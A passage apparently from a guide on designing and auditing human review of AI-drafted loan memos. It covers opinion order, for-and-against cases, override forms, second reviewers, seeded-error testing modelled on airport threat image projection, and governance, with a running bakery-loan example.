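The order mattered less in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians that Everett, Bunning and colleagues report in *From Tool to Teammate*. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. When the AI is that accurate, people lose little by seeing its opinion first. A lender has more reason to care about the order if it employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's rare mistakes.

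The trial also found that the AI often repeated the clinician's thinking when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A lender should therefore hide the reviewer's provisional view from the AI until the AI has finished its draft. Otherwise, the two may agree only because the AI has copied the reviewer.

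People may not defend a view even after writing it down. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers estimated the probability of each answer to difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language. They then saw an AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They ended up more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They knew little about the subjects, so their first estimates gave them little to defend.

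Reviewers who do have a provisional view may hold on to it too firmly, even when the AI correctly contradicts it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. People whose answer was right kept it in 80% of cases when wrong advice contradicted it, but people whose answer was wrong adopted right advice in only 34% of cases.

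The evidence supports using this design selectively. It suits business loans where an experienced reviewer can work out something important, such as recurring cash flow, from the file alone. It helps less when a loan is hard to assess because many figures interact, since the reviewer's first view may be little better than a guess.

### A case for and a case against

A memo that argues for approval leaves the reviewer to think of the objections. The AI can instead write the strongest case for the loan and the strongest case against it, using the same documents and giving each about the same space.

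The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested something similar, and reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. Overall, people who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but this difference could have been due to chance. The arguments also made people's stated confidence match their results less closely.

The opposing case may also be inaccurate. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes a study in which explanations for every option reduced reliance on incorrect explanations, but the model often struggled to write accurate counterarguments. In other research, an interactive "devil's advocate" that challenged the AI's recommendation helped groups decide more accurately. This approach could suit a loan committee whose members have all read the same memo.

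A model that has misread the bakery's cash flow may well repeat the mistake in both the case for the loan and the case against it. In the case against, it could warn that used ovens are hard to resell and still give coverage as 1.33. The lender can reduce this risk by asking for specific objections, such as parts of the cash flow that might not recur. Okumura's models became more cautious about causes when a follow-up prompt raised the issue, so a direct question about one-off income might also help.

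There is some case against every loan, and a persuasive one could lead a reviewer to refuse a sound borrower. The AI should therefore be allowed to report that it found only weak objections, even though a short column of objections beside a full column of reasons to lend looks less balanced.

### Figures, gaps and doubts

Linking each figure to its source page makes an invented or miscopied number easy to catch. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources made people less willing to ask a language model follow-up questions. A reviewer who sees a link beside a figure may feel that someone has already resolved any questions about it.

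Many reviewers won't open the link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people inspect the evidence behind linked sources while doing a task. Those who do can still become more confident in a wrong answer, as the freelancers did after 20 minutes of research. The freelancers may have counted every true detail as support for the conclusion.

An AI-written list of things to check did not make reviewers more accurate overall. Half of the freelancers also received research questions generated by the model whose answers they were checking, and in the first wave of the experiment this group was slightly less accurate, at 72% against 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A bank's own credit staff could probably write a better list, since they know which mistakes the tool tends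 to make.

For the bakery, a breakdown of the 120,000 by source would help more than a link. The breakdown depends on the AI classifying the payments correctly, so the draft should also show the largest individual receipts under the names on the bank statement.

The draft should also list any required documents that are missing from the file. Ordinary software can find them by comparing the file with the bank's list of required documents, and can put them at the top of the draft. Without that list of missing documents, a fluent paragraph about two years of accounts can make the file look complete even when the bank requires three.

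Uncertainty is harder to show well. The European Union paper recommends confidence scores, and *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. But in the meal experiment, adding a percentage when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. A reviewer can follow up on a note that "the source of this 20,000 payment is unclear", but can't tell from "82% confident" which part of the memo to check.

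### Equal effort for agreeing and overriding

Asking for a written reason only for overrides encourages reviewers to agree with the AI, so a lender can ask for a reason whether they agree or override. The form has to ask for something the reviewer can't copy from the memo, such as which figure they traced, what went into it, and what finding would have changed their decision. Otherwise reviewers will just write "agree with analysis".

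Some evidence supports prompts of this kind. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions made them reason about a language model's answer. However, results were discouraging for a task closer to reviewing a memo.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people judged an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

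The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. After the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no prompt. Participants rated the double prompt as the most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate. A bank that asked its staff which form they found useful could easily pick one that doesn't improve their accuracy.

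In separate interviews, the prompts did lead people to return to the source material. A lender might benefit more from a form with a question about a specific number in the borrower's documents than from one with a request for general reflection, but this is a guess that the lender would have to test.

Overriding should also take no more steps than agreeing. The European Union paper notes that tools for intervening can be unclear or slow to respond, and that many systems favour automation over manual input. If a reviewer has 12 minutes per file and the override form takes 20, filling it in uses up the time for that file and most of the next, before any checking. Evidence from the Polish job centres suggests that obstacles like this suppress overrides, but it doesn't show how many errors advisers would have caught without them.

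The screen should make it as easy to change the amount or term, or to ask for more information, as to approve or refuse. A prominent "need more information" button could restore some of the hesitation that AI advice removes. Making overrides easier will probably lead to more needless ones, and asking reviewers for reasons adds a few minutes to every file.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but the result depends heavily on how the lender combines their views. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 drafts were wrong, and the reviewer caught 60% of those while overriding 10% of the sound ones. Suppose the lender adds a second reviewer who has the same rates and works independently.

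| Rule | Wrong drafts caught, of 10 | Sound drafts overridden, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 9 |
| Either reviewer can override | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| Both must agree to override | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Requiring a second signature on overrides, which many managers would regard as an extra safeguard, cuts the number of errors caught in this example from 6 to 3.6, because two people now have to accept a good objection. It also prevents nearly all the needless overrides, so it produces the highest total number of correct decisions.

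Berger and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. In their design, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When there are only two possible answers, the final decision therefore differs from the AI's only if both people choose the other answer. The design was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice, and more accurate in all ten datasets.

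The design was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In 100 cases, it would prevent about 8 needless overrides and let through about 2.7 more errors. It is worth using only if a missed error costs less than about three times as much as a needless override, and a bad $400,000 loan may well cost more than that.

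Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgements that people had already made, and none of the data came from lending. The approach worked badly for spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance. It also needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates, a bank with 40 files a day would need 9 to 20 extra reviews daily.

For large loans, it makes more sense to let either reviewer stop an approval and then have the two discuss their disagreement. The tiebreaker suits smaller, doubtful loans, where errors cost less and needless refusals add up. In both cases, the second reviewer should see the borrower's documents before reading the AI's draft or the colleague's opinion. If both reviewers start from the same memo, they may miss the same insurance payment, and the second review would then add little.

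### The final rationale and the record

The AI's draft can't serve as the final rationale, because it is written before the decision. Once the reviewer has decided, they should write the main reasons in a few lines. The AI can turn these into a finished document, but the reviewer then has to check that it hasn't added any reasons. Any adverse-action notice should be based on this final version. This prevents the mistake in the bakery's decline letter, which cited the collateral as a reason because the original memo had listed it as a risk.

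The record should keep four things apart:

- the AI's original draft, with the version of the tool and a list of the documents it used
- the reviewer's provisional view, with the time they entered it
- every change to the facts, terms or reasons
- the final decision and rationale, with the name of the person who decided

If the versions from before and after the reviewer's edits are kept separate, a colleague can see that coverage fell from 1.33 to 1.11 and why. The bank can also tell whether the reviewer found the error and approved an exception, or never noticed it. A single document with the edits merged in would show an argument for the outcome but hide how the reviewer reached it.

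No experiment in this field shows that better records lead to better lending. The case for them is that lenders need to give applicants accurate reasons and learn from mistakes. They take storage and a few minutes per file. Reviewers may also start entering vague provisional views, because one that turned out to be wrong will look bad in a dispute. The lender can discourage this by making clear that it expects reviewers to change their minds and won't count it against them.

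### The bakery's file under two designs

In the first design, the reviewer has 12 minutes. The memo opens with a recommendation to approve. The reviewer spends six minutes reading it, compares 1.33 with the minimum of 1.25, and follows the cash flow link to a page of accounts, which does show 120,000. The reviewer then clicks "Approve", which doesn't require a written explanation. The error will probably surface a year later, when the bakery sends in new accounts with cash flow of 100,000, or when it misses a payment.

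In the second design, the file goes to full review because the margin is narrow, and the reviewer has 25 minutes. They spend ten minutes on the bank statements and accounts, where the 20,000 payment from an insurer stands out among card payments and transfers from cafés. When they exclude it, the ratio is 1.11. They spend three minutes entering a provisional view that the loan is too large for the bakery's regular income.

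The reviewer then spends seven minutes reading the AI's draft, which gives a case for and a case against and puts coverage at 1.33, compared with the reviewer's 1.11. In the remaining five minutes, the reviewer traces the difference to the insurance payment and proposes a longer term that cuts annual debt payments to 80,000, which brings coverage to 1.25. Calling the owner to confirm that the insurance payment won't recur would take extra time.

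In the second design, the error can show up in the statements, in the itemised cash flow or in the disagreement between the two ratios. But all three checks can fail together if the reviewer forms the provisional view from the AI's summary of the evidence instead of the bank's documents. The reviewer will then start from 120,000 as well, both ratios will be 1.33, and the record will show two apparently independent judgements that agree.

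### Forty files in a day

A reviewer with 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If checking a file properly takes 25 minutes, one reviewer can check 19 in a day, and two can check 38, which is still two short. If breaks, meetings and phone calls leave only six hours for reading, one reviewer can check 14.

The lender can hire more people or sort the files. One reviewer could give 15 files a full 25 minutes each and the other 25 files four minutes each, for a total of 475 minutes. If three of the 15 also need a second reviewer, that adds 75 minutes of the second reviewer's time. The four-minute files are unlikely to get a real review. For consumer loans in the EU or UK, the lender would be safer treating those decisions as automated and providing the safeguards the law requires.

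The lender may still be able to afford more reviewers if it counts the time that AI saves on drafting. If the tool saves an analyst one hour per memo, it saves 40 hours on 40 memos, while raising the review time from 12 minutes to 25 per memo adds less than nine hours. The lender keeps most of the saving, provided it staffs the reviews before assigning the saved hours to new applications.

A daily limit on files would protect the 25 minutes better than a target, because a target rewards reviewers for cutting checks short. After a reviewer completes 19 files, the twentieth should go to a colleague or wait until the next morning.

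## How can a lender tell whether review is real?

A lender can set aside 25 minutes for every file and still not know what its reviewers do with the time. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) recommends it as a starting point for evaluation. But a lender can't use it to tell a good reviewer from a useless one.

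### Two reviewers who override 5%

Suppose 8 of every 100 drafts are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 5 of the wrong drafts and none of the sound ones, while Reviewer B overrides 5 sound drafts and misses all 8 errors. The table also includes a third reviewer, who signs every draft.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Signs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Detection rate | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
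| Needless override rate | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 97 | 87 | 92 |

B does more harm than the colleague who never reads a file, but a report that lists only override rates would make A and B look equally diligent.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the tool improves until only 3 drafts in 100 are wrong and A still catches 62.5% of them, A's override rate falls to about 2%. It would also fall to 2% if the tool stayed the same and A became careless, catching only 2 of the 8 errors in every 100 drafts.

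The override rate also reflects what the employer wants. In an example from the AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Their override rate would partly measure how closely they follow that instruction. Similarly, if a lender set a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by overturning sound drafts, which is quicker than finding wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily show good oversight, and suggests combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

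An override rate of zero is more informative than a nonzero rate. If the lender knows that about 8% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who has accepted 200 in a row has probably missed about 16 errors, unless they corrected some drafts without changing the outcome.

### What the logs can show

Review software can log how long a reviewer keeps a file open, which documents they open, what they edit and what reasons they enter. A lender can use these logs to detect a missing review more reliably than to confirm a real one.

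*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared traces like these with whether people caught mistakes. In the study, 36 people used an AI agent to write six short programs. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The bakery's memo similarly passes the policy check with a wrong figure, although a programmer can test code in seconds and a loan officer has no such test.

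Time spent was the clearest sign of real review. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect, so finding an error can lead to a long session as well as result from one. A lender also can't tell from the time alone whether a reviewer worked carefully for an hour or just left the file open. A very short time is better evidence that the review wasn't real, since nobody can trace an unfamiliar firm's cash flow in forty seconds.

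Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement didn't distinguish the defects people caught from those they missed. Eye tracking and heart rate were no more reliable. When people caught a defect, they had spent 62% of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. When they missed one, the figure was 43%. A lender that rewards keyboard and mouse activity could therefore reward the wrong reviewers.

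Some edits only reword the draft, so the lender should count only changes to the figures, terms or reasons, and should expect none when a draft is sound. A reviewer can easily fake reading the documents just by opening them. But if a reviewer approved a loan that depends on cash flow without opening the accounts or bank statements, the lender can be fairly sure that they didn't check the cash flow.

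A written reason is better evidence of review if it includes a fact that isn't in the AI's draft, such as "20,000 of this is an insurance payment". But reviewers can fake reasons by asking a chatbot for two plausible sentences. A manager will learn more by asking the reviewer about the file the next day, though this takes ten minutes of each person's time. In *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI systems, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A log of overrides alone would leave out the files where a reviewer wrongly agreed with the AI.

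Reviewers' confidence is nearly worthless as evidence of real review. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the program 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better evidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, and they would probably stop being useful even for that once a bonus depended on them.

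In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against company filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time saved, the careless analyst does better. Lijo proposes having someone who doesn't know how the work was produced audit it and count the "escaped defects", the errors that got through.

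### Threats that aren't there

An audit of ordinary files is slow because most of them contain no error. A lender can get a detection rate faster by putting known faults, called seeded errors, into some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

Airports have tested their security staff this way for over twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulations in many countries require TIP. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Screeners also see threats more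 often with TIP, which should help them notice real ones.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It analyses 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the smuggled items, so TIP was better at ranking screeners than at estimating how many real threats they would catch.

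Test items that are too easy also make the ranking unreliable. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, who found nearly all the fictional threats, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 hold baggage screeners, who had harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The hold baggage system also used whole prepared images instead of inserting an item into the image of a passenger's bag, which may explain part of the difference.

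Half of the hold baggage test images contained no threat. Such images are necessary because a screener who raises the alarm at everything will find every bomb. In cabin baggage, screeners raised an alarm with no fictional threat present on between 0% and 19% of bags.

Baggage screeners sometimes spot a fictional threat because it looks artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found, in a simulated task with 83 screeners, that threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, as they did in about one image in six. The researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so a seeded test can be useful without being perfectly realistic.

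Unlike an X-ray, a credit memo may leave out the most important fact. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a task closer to credit review. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

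### Building the test

The lender first needs to know what its drafting tool gets wrong. Experienced staff check a random sample of real drafts against the full files and sort the mistakes into wrong facts, omissions and bad inferences. An unfaithful rationale is a poor choice for a seeded error, because a reviewer usually can't detect it from the file.

They then choose closed files where they agree on the right decision, and plant in each draft one error that reverses the recommendation. Some errors should lead to a wrong approval and others to a wrong refusal. If the tool would repeat a wrong figure throughout the memo, the altered draft must repeat it too. The test also needs closed files with sound drafts, to measure needless overrides and because reviewers could otherwise learn that every closed file contains an error.

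The lender mixes these files into the normal queue at random, across reviewers and times of day. It then scores separately whether the reviewer identified the fault and whether they made the right decision. Experts in *EduPanel* changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, only slightly more than the 17% they changed after seeing a correct output, although they agreed with the planted errors much less. A loan officer may likewise notice a problem and then either sign anyway or properly approve an exception.

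Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors. The detection rate is 75%, but another 60 files would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.75, n is 60 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%. It would be wider if a few reviewers handled most of the files, since one person's results tend to resemble each other.

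The overall rate also depends on which errors the lender planted:

| Type of error | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Bad inference | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Omission | 12 of 20 | 60% |

If 60% of the tool's real mistakes are omissions, 30% are bad inferences and 10% are wrong facts, and reviewers catch 60%, 70% and 95% of these respectively, the expected detection rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 67%. A lender that tests reviewers by planting mostly wrong figures, which are the easiest errors to invent, will overestimate this rate.

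The same 60 files give little information about any one reviewer. If six reviewers handled ten each and one caught seven, the interval for that reviewer's catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7, acceptable for a first indication, required 93 to 189 fictional threats per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9, preferable if a score affects someone's job, required 357 to 728.

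A reviewer who handles 19 files a day for 220 days sees 4,180 a year. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, about 121 of those would be seeded, and reviewing them at 25 minutes each would take about 50 hours. That many seeded files might be enough to rank reviewers roughly, if reviewers differ as much as screeners do, but not to justify dismissing anyone.

### Keeping test files away from applicants

At the airport, a screener who spotted a fictional threat had to examine the bag again without it. A lender could likewise put a faulty draft into a live application and replace it once the reviewer has responded. Closed files are safer, because if the replacement failed in a live application, a real applicant could lose a loan or get one they couldn't repay.

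Even these test files need controls. Someone outside the lending team should keep a register of them, and the systems that release money, send letters and search credit bureaus should reject the files' reference numbers. The test ends when the reviewer submits a decision, and the lender checks the register against its payments and letters at the end of each day. The lender also has to keep test decisions out of its lending statistics and any data it uses to improve the AI. Changing names and other identifying details protects the original applicants, though data protection law may still apply if somebody could recognise them.

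One weakness of testing with closed files is that a good reviewer may want to phone the bakery's owner, who got an answer two years ago. The lender can give the reviewer a telephone number that reaches a colleague playing the owner. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

Reviewers should know that the lender seeds errors, but not which files contain them. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them, and it still predicted their results in covert tests. Secret tests could damage trust between staff and management, and employment or privacy law may require notice. Reviewers who expect tests will probably read more carefully, so their scores may overstate how well they worked before testing began. But if the testing continues all year, the extra care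 becomes part of normal work.

Seeded errors would be more useful spread through the year than confined to an annual test week, because alertness can fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when they had seen the agent's code visibly fail in the previous task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

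Immediate feedback helps reviewers learn, but the lender should give it only after a decision and never announce beforehand that a file is not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who learn that a bag contains no fictional threat may wrongly assume it contains no real threat either.

### A second reviewer who never sees the draft

Seeded errors test only for mistakes the lender has thought of. To find others, the lender can have a second person decide a sample of real files again. This reviewer gets the borrower's documents and the lending policy, but not the AI's draft, the first reviewer's notes or the outcome. The second reviewer calculates the main figures and records a decision with reasons. The lender then compares the two decisions, and a third person examines any disagreement.

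The sample must include files on which the reviewer agreed with the AI, since all the missed errors are there. Suppose reviewers accept 950 AI recommendations in a month and override 50. The lender rechecks all 50 overrides and a random 100 of the accepted recommendations. It finds that 30 of the overrides were justified and that 6 of the 100 accepted recommendations were wrong. If the same share holds for all 950, reviewers caught 30 errors and missed about 57, a detection rate of about 34%. If the lender had rechecked only the overrides, it would have learned that 60% of them were justified, but it could not have estimated how many errors reviewers missed.

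Most of the uncertainty comes from those 6 files. The 95% interval for 6 in 100 is 2.8% to 12.5%, so the number of missed errors could be from about 26 to 119, and the detection rate from about 20% to 53%. Reviewing 150 files a second time would take 62.5 hours at 25 minutes each.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the lender rechecks 30 accepted files and finds nothing wrong, the true share of wrong files could still be as high as 9.5%. Lijo explains that to be 95% confident a rate is below some limit, the number of checks, all without errors, must be roughly 3 divided by that limit. For a limit of 1%, the lender would need to recheck about 300 files.

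The second reviewer will also make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the first. Some disagreements will be reasonable differences of judgement. The lender can estimate how much disagreement is normal by having two people independently decide the same set of files without the AI.

### Differences between reviewers and applicants

Comparisons between reviewers are fair only if the lender assigns files at random. Otherwise, the most experienced reviewer may have the lowest detection rate because they get the hardest loans. With random assignment, a large difference in override rates, such as 2% for one reviewer and 15% for another, is worth investigating, but second reviews of their files are needed to show which reviewer is right.

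Reviewers may also be careful with some applicants and careless with others. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, hiring managers often focused on candidates with high automated scores. In its case study, a manager reads about the "green" candidates but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager properly reviews the others. A lender should therefore measure reading times and detection rates separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals.

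Seeded files can also show whether an applicant's apparent ethnicity affects how often reviewers correct the AI. The lender takes 30 files in which the AI wrongly recommends refusal and makes two versions of each, identical except for a name typical of one ethnic group or another. Each reviewer sees only one version of a file. Suppose reviewers correct 21 of the 30 refusals (70%) for one group and 12 of the 30 (40%) for the other. The difference is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 6 to 54. The lender couldn't say precisely how large the gap is, but would have good reason to act. This test works even if the lender has no data on its real applicants' ethnicity.

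The number of complaints is a weaker signal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not object because they don't know how or fear the consequences. It recommends also checking how accessible the procedure is, how often objections succeed, and whether a different person really re-examines the case.

### Why repayment is a slow and partial check

Loan repayment is a poor way to judge reviewers because it takes years to observe and depends heavily on luck. Suppose a reviewer approves 500 loans, of which 20 should have failed the lender's policy. If sound loans default 3% of the time and faulty ones 9%, the lender can expect 16.2 defaults, compared with 15 if all the loans were sound. Chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by about 4, so the lender couldn't detect the 20 mistakes from the number of defaults.

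A good decision can also end in default. A reviewer may correctly judge that a café can afford its loan, and the café may still default because the council closes the street for a year.

Refused applicants produce no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision being examined also determines which cases get a label, here "repaid" or "defaulted".

Random assignment of files solves part of the problem. Suppose that a strict and a lenient reviewer each receive 100 similar applications. The strict one approves 50, with 1 default, and the lenient one approves 80, with 4. If the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 30 borrowers account for about 3 defaults and 27 repaid loans. The lender can use these figures to work out whether the strict reviewer's caution is worth the lost business. But the lender learns nothing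 about the 20 applicants whom both would refuse. Credit bureau records may show how some of them handled loans from other lenders, but on different terms. Lending to a random few of them would produce direct evidence, at the risk of giving people debts they can't afford.

Defaults are most useful as a reason to reopen files. Someone who didn't make the original decision then checks whether the loan's weakness was already visible in the documents. This reviewer should also get files from repaid loans, with all outcomes hidden, because almost any file looks suspicious to someone who knows the borrower stopped paying.

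### Who should run the tests

The reviewer's manager sees problems first and can change the workload the same day. But the manager may also have set the targets that made reviewers hurry, and a poor detection rate reflects badly on the manager as well as the reviewer. Managers should therefore follow the daily figures but not choose which files are seeded with errors or score the results.

Many banks have an independent loan review team, which re-examines loans after approval and doesn't report to the people who made them. This team has the credit expertise to run blind second reviews. It usually reviews loans on the bank's books, so the bank would have to extend its work to refused applications. The bank would also have to withhold the AI's draft from reviewers, at least until they have reached their own view.

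Model validation staff test the drafting tool. They can estimate how often it makes each type of mistake, which gives the seeded test a realistic mix of errors. Because the federal guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, a US bank may have to assign them this job explicitly. They should also test the reviewers and the tool together whenever the tool changes.

Internal audit checks that the other teams ran the tests as planned, that nobody told the reviewers which files were seeded, and that bad results reached the board and led to changes. It doesn't need to decide any loans to do this. A small lender without all these teams can pay an outside credit specialist to recheck files, provided the specialist doesn't report to the head of lending.

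Whoever runs the tests needs the power to act on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight of individual cases from systemic and compliance oversight. In its example of an AI that evaluates applicants, people in the real-time role can ignore the AI and assess an applicant themselves, while those in the other two roles can stop the evaluation module. A loan review team that can only write a report will struggle to stop a tool that the lending department likes.

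### What should follow from a bad result

The lender should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept 55%. The ICO expects organisations to document a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance when they test, but doesn't say what these should be. They should depend on what a missed error costs the lender, so they would be stricter for $400,000 business loans than for small overdrafts. The lender should also limit needless overrides, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything.

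Suppose a bank requires a detection rate of at least 70%. If reviewers catch 54 of 60 seeded errors, the interval is about 80% to 95%, and they pass. If they catch 30, it is about 38% to 62%, and they fail. If they catch 45, the interval of 63% to 84% includes the threshold, so the bank should continue testing before it decides whether to intervene.

The pattern of missed errors suggests what to change. Retraining makes sense if a few reviewers miss errors that their colleagues catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so some of the difference may be skill that a short course won't provide. If reviewers catch most errors in the morning and few late in the day, the bank should give them fewer files. If nearly everyone misses one-off income, it should redesign the draft to list each large receipt separately.

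The bank then has to find out whether the change worked. It can give the new design to a random half of its reviewers and compare the share of seeded errors each group catches. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 seeded errors in each group. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems, and that nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases.

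While it makes these changes, the bank can return to manually written memos for the affected loans. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on such a fallback and how long it can last. The bank should also reopen past decisions, starting with approved loans it hasn't yet paid out and recent refusals, where a correction can still help the applicant.

If reviewers continue to miss most errors, the lender should stop claiming that a person decides. The ICO gives employers in this position a choice between making human involvement meaningful for every candidate and applying the safeguards for automated decisions. A UK lender has the same choice for consumer loans, but an EU lender would also need a legal ground for automating them. For business loans, the bank must follow its own rules on who may approve them. If its board authorised an experienced officer to lend up to $400,000, that authority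 does not extend to the drafting tool, and the board should decide what limit, if any, the tool gets.
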